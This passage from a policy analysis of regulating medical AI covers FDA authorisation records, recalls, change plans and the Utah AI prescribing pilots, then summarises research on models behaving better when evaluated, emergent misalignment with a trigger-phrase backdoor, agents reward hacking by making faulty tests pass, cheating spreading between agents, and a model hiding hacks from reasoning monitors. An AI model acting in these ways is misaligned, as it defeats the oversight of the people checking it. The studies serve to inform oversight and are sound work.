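The statistics above all assume that test cases resemble real use, and this assumption matters most. If a model recognises an evaluation and behaves better during it, its chance of wrongly passing could be close to 100% instead of 5%, and collecting more of the same test data wouldn't help. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues similarly that oversight in general requires an overseer who can evaluate the system independently. He rates the FDA's accountability arrangements for AI devices as strong, but notes that most of those devices are narrow enough for the agency's reviewers to assess.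 His ratings are one person's judgment, and he acknowledges that his six cases can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

The other assumptions are easier to repair. A regulator could require approval before internal use, or before a company releases weights that it can't take back. It could also limit the licence to a few dangerous capabilities, which would make the product easier to define.

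Any such licence would need a rule for updates, and bio-creep can raise a model's dangerous capabilities as well as lower its performance. Suppose a developer has to fully retest a model for hacking ability whenever an update raises its score by 10 points or more over the previous version. Five updates of 8 points each could take the score from 30% to 70% without a full retest. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one that was fully tested, the second update triggers a full retest.

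## What the record of authorised medical AI shows

The arguments about tiers and updates relied heavily on simulations and invented figures. The FDA has authorised AI devices since 1995, starting with two systems that screened for cervical cancer, so there is also evidence from real products. Researchers have counted these devices, read their public FDA summaries and matched them to recalls and injury reports. None of these studies is an experiment, and most rely on what the FDA publishes.

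### Almost every device is in the same tier

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide. About 76% are for radiology. In a slightly older count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts cardiovascular devices second at 9% and neurology third at 5%. The FDA builds the list by searching its documents for AI-related terms and doesn't consider it complete.

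Of the 1,614 entries, IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 with 510(k) clearance, 40 with a De Novo classification and 21 with premarket approval. The risk classes vary even less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 and lists all of them as Class II. Three had premarket approval, which is normally for Class III, so a few of the labels may be wrong. Even so, the American classes do little to distinguish one AI device from another.

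### Few plans for change, and no sign of learning in use

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using these plans haven't been identified. Some makers may not need a plan because they expect to make only minor changes.

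*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimising the algorithm. None of the public summaries describes continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans are confidential and some may include these things, but a hospital can't find out from the FDA's website when its software will be retrained.

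These studies count plans rather than updates, so they don't show how often makers have used the plans. One documented case is Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a form of lung scarring. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the developers hadn't used in training. The maker also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in subgroups. Keeping the original targets limits bio-creep, the gradual decline described in the previous section.

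No study reviewed here identifies an authorised device that retrains itself during use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, still describes marketed devices as generally locked. Some devices adapt their output to a patient. An insulin calculator, for example, may raise the dose after a week of high readings, but it does so by a fixed rule. The FDA's record is therefore evidence about locked products with occasional updates, and regulators have almost no experience with software that retrains itself.

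### The evidence behind an authorisation

Lin and colleagues read the public summary for each of the 691 devices they studied. Of these summaries, 323 (47%) lacked a study design. More than half of the 691 had no sample size, and among those that did, the median was 300. Only 31 included any demographic characteristics of the people studied.

Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three summaries reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Patient outcomes aren't always the right test, since software that measures a tumour mainly has to measure it accurately. But only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, a basic measure of accuracy.

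A summary can omit evidence that the FDA saw, so these figures measure public reporting better than they measure testing. Summaries reported some assessment of bias between groups for 19% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 3% of earlier ones, but the share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Gaps in evidence can also pass from one device to the next, because a 510(k) applicant compares its product with a predicate that may never have had a clinical study. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a third of 510(k)-cleared AI devices back to devices without AI.

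### Do better-tested devices fail less often?

Recalls are the most common measure of failure in these studies. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix or a new label, or a removal from the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and specialty.

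*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The count of recalled devices depends on how researchers match the databases. The two teams started from versions of the same FDA list only months apart, but one found 40% more recalled devices than the other.

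Ren and colleagues' raw figures also appear to favour clinical testing.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Eligible for review by an outside body | 437 | 24 (5.5%) |
| Not eligible for outside review | 466 | 19 (4.1%) |

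Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But devices with hardware had nearly six times the recall rate of software alone, perhaps because motors, batteries and probes can fail as well as code. If 60% of the unstudied devices and 6% of the studied ones contained hardware, and testing made no difference, the recall rates would be about 8.1% for unstudied devices and 2.7% for studied ones, which is close to the real gap.

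That split is invented, and the real one is probably less extreme. After adjusting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical device has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8% respectively, overlap almost completely.

This estimate could be too low for two reasons. The statistical method shrinks weak associations towards zero. The model also adjusts for problems that users or makers reported after release, and if clinical studies reduce recalls by preventing those problems, the adjustment removes part of the benefit from the estimate. Testing probably has a modest protective effect, but nobody has measured its size well.

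In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 model for predicting recalls, the strongest predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. The model uses Lee and colleagues' dataset, so it doesn't independently support their result, and any bias in that data would affect both.

It is even harder to tell whether devices in higher tiers fail less often. If makers recall about 5% of AI devices, we would expect about one recall among the 21 with premarket approval, with a one-in-three chance of none. The best proxy for tier in Ren and colleagues' data is whether a device is eligible for review by an outside body, since high-risk and De Novo devices are not. The ineligible devices had fewer recalls in the raw figures, but after adjustment their hazard was 1.67 times that of the others, with a range from 0.86 to 5.05. The data are compatible with no difference. Even a clear difference would be hard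 to interpret, because riskier devices get stricter review and could fail more often than simple ones while still failing less than they would have without it.

Recalls also depend on people noticing a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Large companies probably also sell more units to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

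Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for 510(k) devices generally. That percentage counts only devices that were recalled, and 96.6% of all the devices had no recall in their first year. Part of the difference may come from the age of the devices. A product cleared 18 months ago can't have had a recall in its third year, so early recalls will make up a larger share of the total in a younger group.

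### Why injury reports miss wrong outputs

The FDA's other main source is its database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

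The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its own table doesn't support that figure. The four product codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, so four devices can't account for more than that. The reports are still highly concentrated. A system for identifying microbes has 319 and a blood glucose monitor has 275, while hundreds of devices have none.

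A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each product, and a careful company may report more than a careless one. Two of the 943 reports record a death, but the reporter didn't link the death to the device in either case. None of the reports gives the location of the event, so researchers can't check whether errors cluster in a particular kind of hospital.

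The system began with hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a single failure is often visible, as when a probe cracks. If a program tells a patient that she has an 80% chance of a disease and she turns out not to have it, that isn't necessarily a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. In Babic and colleagues' example, only 30 of 100 patients given that 80% estimate have the disease, so the program's predictions are badly wrong, but no individual case proves it.

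Drift can also go unreported. If a program that used to miss 5 cancers in 100 now misses 8, each extra miss looks like an ordinary error to the doctor who finds it. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline isn't a reportable event. Doctors who find a program useless may also stop looking at its results without telling the manufacturer.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to the FDA every three months on changes to their training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance. This would reveal problems that individual reports can't, although measuring performance would still require finding out which patients actually had the disease.

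Better statistics would also help with cases like TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), Reuters found eight reports of malfunctions or injuries from the roughly three years before the maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 from the years since, including at least 10 injuries. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects the injuries to the device or its AI.

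That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year. The rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, and the database doesn't show whether they did. Across all the listed AI devices, Reuters counted 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may include AI errors that nobody recognised.

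The FDA has also lost some of the staff who could investigate. According to Reuters, one unit's scientists used to try to break devices' models and check whether their performance declined over time. About 15 of its 40 AI scientists left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

### What UpDoc's language model may do

On 25 June 2026, the company UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance to 23 December 2025. But a few months after the announcement, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. The outlet added that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way.

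The clearance documents explain much of the conflict. In them, the FDA (2025) classifies UpDoc as a Class II drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a regulation originally named for lung-function calculators. The doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software applies the doctor's rule.

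The published documents never mention AI or a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service" that accepts data by voice or chat, and a separate "Clinical Service". According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. From these accounts, the model appears to be allowed to collect information and help give the patient instructions, but not to choose a dose or interpret a symptom. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's protocol doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

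The FDA has cleared a product that, according to its maker, contains a language model, but it hasn't authorised a language model to make a medical decision. The spokesperson's statement is accurate if "generative AI-enabled device" means a product whose medical function is generative. That is probably what it means, though the FDA hasn't confirmed this. MedTech Dive's broader statement is misleading because UpDoc's conversational interface is part of a regulated device.

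The arrangement greatly limits what the model can do wrong, but the model's errors can still affect the dose. Suppose a patient taking 20 units says her glucose is 118, and the model records it as 180. With a target of 80 to 130, the algorithm might raise a dose it should have left alone. By default, the software limits each change to 20%, so the next dose could be at most 24 units. Three such errors in a row could raise it to about 35 units, unless the doctor had set a lower maximum.

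UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it properly, but the public summary does not report how often the product records a number wrongly or misstates a dose in conversation. The FDA compared the product with an older calculator in which patients type their readings on a keypad. That comparison is a good basis for judging the dosing but a weaker one for judging the conversation, because the older calculator doesn't have to recognise speech.

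The device also has a change plan with five categories: default settings, more types of insulin, more options within the existing dosing logic, interface changes and new ways of entering data. None explicitly includes replacing the language model. If a supplier released a new version, UpDoc would have to decide whether the change fitted one of the categories and, if not, whether it needed a new application.

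Other generative products reach patients with less review. The glucose sensor maker Dexcom added generative wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter products in 2024 and said they didn't require a submission. MedTech Dive also describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data on real patients while exempt from authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

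### Utah's acne prescriptions

UpDoc's model works within a plan that a doctor has written. In Utah, Nolla Health is testing AI that issues new prescriptions for acne. The company announced the state's authorisation on 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. On the FDA's 2026 grid, it would probably sit towards the autonomous end but fairly low on the consequence axis.

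The permission comes from a 12-month agreement in which the state relaxes some of its own rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the agreement is not a state endorsement of the technology. Federal law still applies, and patients who suffer physical harm keep most of their rights to sue. Elsewhere, the Utah Department of Commerce says such agreements let it collect data before it makes policy.

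*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages, with physicians supervising the software less closely as it treats more patients. The last column below uses the 3/n rule from earlier sections, assuming that reviewers would recognise any serious error and find none.

| Patients | What a physician does | What a clean record would rule out, with 95% confidence |
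|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | A serious error rate above about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | A rate above about 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage protects patients well if the physicians are careful, because they can stop a bad prescription. But 100 cases without a serious error are weak evidence for removing that protection. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients.

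In the second stage, physicians find errors only after the software has made its decision. This may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, since the patient can stop using it. But some of the most harmful errors may be hard to see in the patient's record. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant and the software doesn't ask, the record may look fine to the physician who reviews it.

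The weekly samples are mainly useful for detecting large changes. Suppose physicians review 20 prescriptions a week and one in 500 contains a serious error. They would find a serious error about once every 25 weeks. In that time, a service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a week would make about 50.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, follows a similar pattern. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone, then review a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is a better design because a good record with one class provides little evidence about another.

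Doctronic's main published evidence was its own claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. That agreement rate doesn't show that the system is safe, because the remaining 1% could be harmless differences in judgment or dangerous mistakes, and the system could also agree with a physician who is wrong. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

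The stages in both pilots depend on how many cases the software has handled. A stronger rule would also set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage and an error rate above which the software would return to full review. It would restart the case count after a major update.

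## What experiments show about oversight, reliability and small changes

The Utah pilots rely on physicians to notice bad prescriptions, and change plans rely on updates doing roughly what the maker expects. There is little evidence on either point from products on the market. Most of it comes from experiments, usually with general-purpose models and simulated tasks.

### Keeping a model within its intended use

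The medical schemes assume that a product does roughly what its maker says it is for. In March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter published a test of that assumption for language models. They wrote cases in which a clinician describes a patient, asks for advice, and asks again as the situation develops. They showed GPT-4 and Llama-3 examples of answers that FDA guidance would not treat as coming from a device. They ran every combination of inputs five times because the models' answers vary between runs.

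Both models gave device-like advice anyway across a broad range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies, as Weissman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training.

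Device-like advice isn't necessarily bad, and one answer doesn't turn a model into a device, because under US law that depends on what the maker intends. The FDA has also since relaxed its position on some software that gives professionals a single recommendation. GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But each case was run only five times, so a model that stayed within bounds every time could still break them in up to 45% of future runs of that case, with 95% confidence.

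Medical disclaimers, a visible safeguard, have become rare in newer models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) covers answers to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of language model answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A disclaimer wouldn't have made the advice less directive in the FDA's view, but it at least reminded users of the model's stated purpose. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models still come with statements that they are not for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

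Weissman suggests that developers could find better ways to hold a model to its approved use. Regulators could also treat models differently depending on whether clinicians or bystanders use them, or create a route to market for general decision support that isn't tied to a particular condition. He thinks a general route would probably be easier than holding a model to a single use, but doesn't think anyone knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. Until someone does, a maker's statement of intended use is weak evidence about a general-purpose model unless the maker has also tested whether the finished device keeps to that use. The FDA's proposed tests for staying within scope would check this for medical products.

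### Do people catch wrong advice?

The IMDRF ranks software that informs or drives a decision below software that makes a diagnosis, and the FDA's grid ranks advice below independent action. Both rank the software lower because a person decides what to do with its output. But people tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias.

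*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11.

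These figures imply a break-even point. Suppose a hospital's program behaves like the good model in most cases and like the biased one in the rest. It does more harm than good once the biased share passes

2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%.

Jabbour and colleagues also randomly assigned some clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, an image highlighting what the model had relied on. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and the improvement over predictions alone was too small to distinguish from chance. This casts some doubt on the US exclusion for decision support, which depends on letting professionals review the basis for a recommendation. But a highlighted X-ray is a crude explanation, and a cited guideline or a worked calculation might help more.

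Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, so the 45% figure is imprecise.

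Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. One group received sound AI advice on six written cases, and the other received advice with planted errors in three of them. The second group scored about 14 points lower. Part of that gap comes from the loss of useful help, because the first group had good advice rather than none.

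The IMDRF treats available time as a sign that users can catch mistakes, but the clinicians in these experiments missed many errors even though none of them was treating a live emergency. The FDA similarly assumes that nobody can adequately review advice in a "time-critical emergency", but Weissman points out that the agency hasn't clearly defined the terms this assumption relies on.

In the grid section's example, 50 people would be seriously harmed without a reviewer, and a nurse who caught nine in ten errors reduced that to 5. If the nurse caught only about 45%, as the most experienced readers in the mammography experiment did, about 27 people would be harmed. At the least experienced readers' rate, it would be 40. We shouldn't expect the same rates for chest pain as for mammograms, but the calculation shows how much a tier can depend on an unmeasured catch rate. A human check deserves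 some credit, and the maker should have to show how much by planting errors and counting how many the intended users find.

Users' mistakes can also cause software to make errors. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which users gave an AI agent plausible but wrong advice about computer tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and a warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. If a doctor enters a mistaken hunch, the software may therefore repeat it, and the doctor may take this for a second opinion.

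### Small changes with wide effects

*Emergent misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the best-known case of an update with unexpected effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and praise for AI ruling over humans.

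If each example had about 300 tokens, the training data came to about 2 million tokens. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on that much data would take about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, less than one two-millionth of the threshold in the EU's one-third compute rule.

When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. Two training sets with the same outputs can therefore have very different effects, and someone who checks only whether the outputs are correct could miss the difference. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase may find nothing wrong, which matters if an outsider has slipped harmful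 examples into the training data, known as data poisoning.

The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, and most answers were still acceptable. The training data also contained examples of bad conduct, which a maker's extra X-rays or insulin questions normally wouldn't. Ordinary updates probably carry much less risk of this failure. Still, Usama and Qadir's measurements of leakage, described in the section on formal arguments, show that harmless-looking updates can change decisions well outside their declared scope.

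Later work studied reward hacking instead of insecure code. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading rather than doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites several studies in which models that learned to reward hack on some tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. In one of these studies (Taylor et al., 2025), the models learned to reward hack on harmless tasks.

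Vaid's own experiments show that behaviour can shift widely without any training. He gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

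Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid added one sentence stating that code would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). The sentence was true and didn't ask for cheating. Adding it counts as zero operations by the EU's measure. The FDA counts changes to prompts among the ways a generative device evolves, but a maker could easily regard a sentence like this as routine documentation.

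The effect also carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem where they saw no earlier submissions, compared with 32% of agents that had started without seeing any. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline. Fine-tuning changes the model for every later user, whereas starting a new conversation removes most of this effect. A device that remembers a patient for months would not be reset in this way.

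The practical problem for a change plan is deciding what to test. The maker of the feeding tube software tests a new version on feeding tubes, and the plan's subgroup limits cover patients and equipment. That is enough for software that only flags images. But a maker that fine-tunes a chatbot to explain insulin better would also need to test its answers on topics the maker had no reason to think the change had affected.

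### When good scores hide unreliable behaviour

Most of the tests in these schemes measure a model's average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are right every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

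*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants to get credit for a family of questions, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve something in every family when one success in four was enough, so they mostly had the ability but didn't apply it every time.

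Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. But the same arithmetic affects patients. If a diabetes app's language model records spoken glucose readings correctly 97% of the time, a patient who reports one reading a day has about a 40% chance of getting through a month without an error.

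The gap was much larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the difference between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A device maker that switched to a cheaper model could get almost the same score on a test that counts the best of several attempts, while patients, who usually ask once, get far less reliable answers.

These error rates don't carry over to clinics. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. This makes the benchmark harder for models than a random set of easy questions. It also leaves out long conversations and tool use, where errors could build up. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. These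 results matter for anyone who wants a general-purpose model to read skin photographs, but they are weak evidence about a specialised program trained for that job.

The FDA's discussion paper already proposes repeated runs and paraphrased questions among its tests of robustness. The harder problem is a score that improves because the model has learned to hide what the score was meant to detect. Google found an example while developing its Gemini 4 Argon model. It had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer.

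According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model started with 100 hacks and the 26% rise reflects the true number.

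| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read the reasoning would see about 10% fewer hacks, and someone who only counted suspicious words would see a 61% improvement, even though hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled.

Google's evidence comes from its after-the-fact analysis of one small training run that wasn't part of any product. But in a similar run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the first run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

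That policy may not be enough. Vaid cites a 2026 experiment in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even though the penalty applied only to their final actions, and the concealment carried over to tasks they hadn't seen. The two results conflict somewhat, which may be due to differences in the model or the strength of the training.

Change plans already keep test data away from the people developing the model, and the same separation would make sense for the supervisory agents that the FDA is considering for monitoring. If a maker retrained a chatbot on the answers a supervisor flagged, a drop in flags could mean that the chatbot had become safer, or that it had learned to give unsafe answers that the supervisor misses. The maker would need a second check that wasn't used in training to tell the difference.

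### Judging parts on their own

Under N12, a software module keeps its own category inside a larger system. Developers increasingly build products from several AI agents that divide a task between them. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that how an agent behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

The first study, by Vaid, included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. In most of them, agents could open a shared file showing what their teammates had submitted. If the file contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents and their instructions were the same in both cases.

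Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent later ones. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, usually labelled "rejected", also cheated. The rejected submission still showed them a method that passed the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label in the file, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted".

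Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

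Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ranking, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that because one of a developer's models had passed, the others would too.

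In a medical example from the second study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

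The agents couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats k patients, it stays within budget only if

4,000k + 500(100 − k) ≤ 100,000, so k ≤ 14.

A program that met the cost target could catch at most half the cases, so agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight programmers.

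With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from a test of the single agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

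Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in the team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did. They often stayed within their assigned module, which is usually what a developer wants from an agent. The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team.

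| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points more | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points more, possibly by chance | 74% |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 points more | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points more | 6% |
| Team with both of the last two | 32 points more | 62% |

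The figures combine all five models. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The written specification seems to have worked differently from the other changes. It made agents more cautious within their own modules, but no more likely to test the whole program.

The percentages in the last column are less certain than the gains, because a language model that had been given each program's results judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or noticed anything. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on the news task. All five models were Anthropic's, and the cost target was artificial, though hospitals do face such trade-offs.

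Evidence from actual medical agents is limited. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small panels of experts. Researchers tested accuracy more consistently than safety, the reliability of intermediate steps or the effect on clinical work.

These results don't make the module rule wrong as a way to assign categories. A sepsis program built by nine agents would have its own definition statement and its own high category, and its maker would have to test the assembled product. The FDA's focus on the finished device leads to the same conclusion. The rule becomes risky when people treat a module's low category, or its good test results, as evidence about the system around it.

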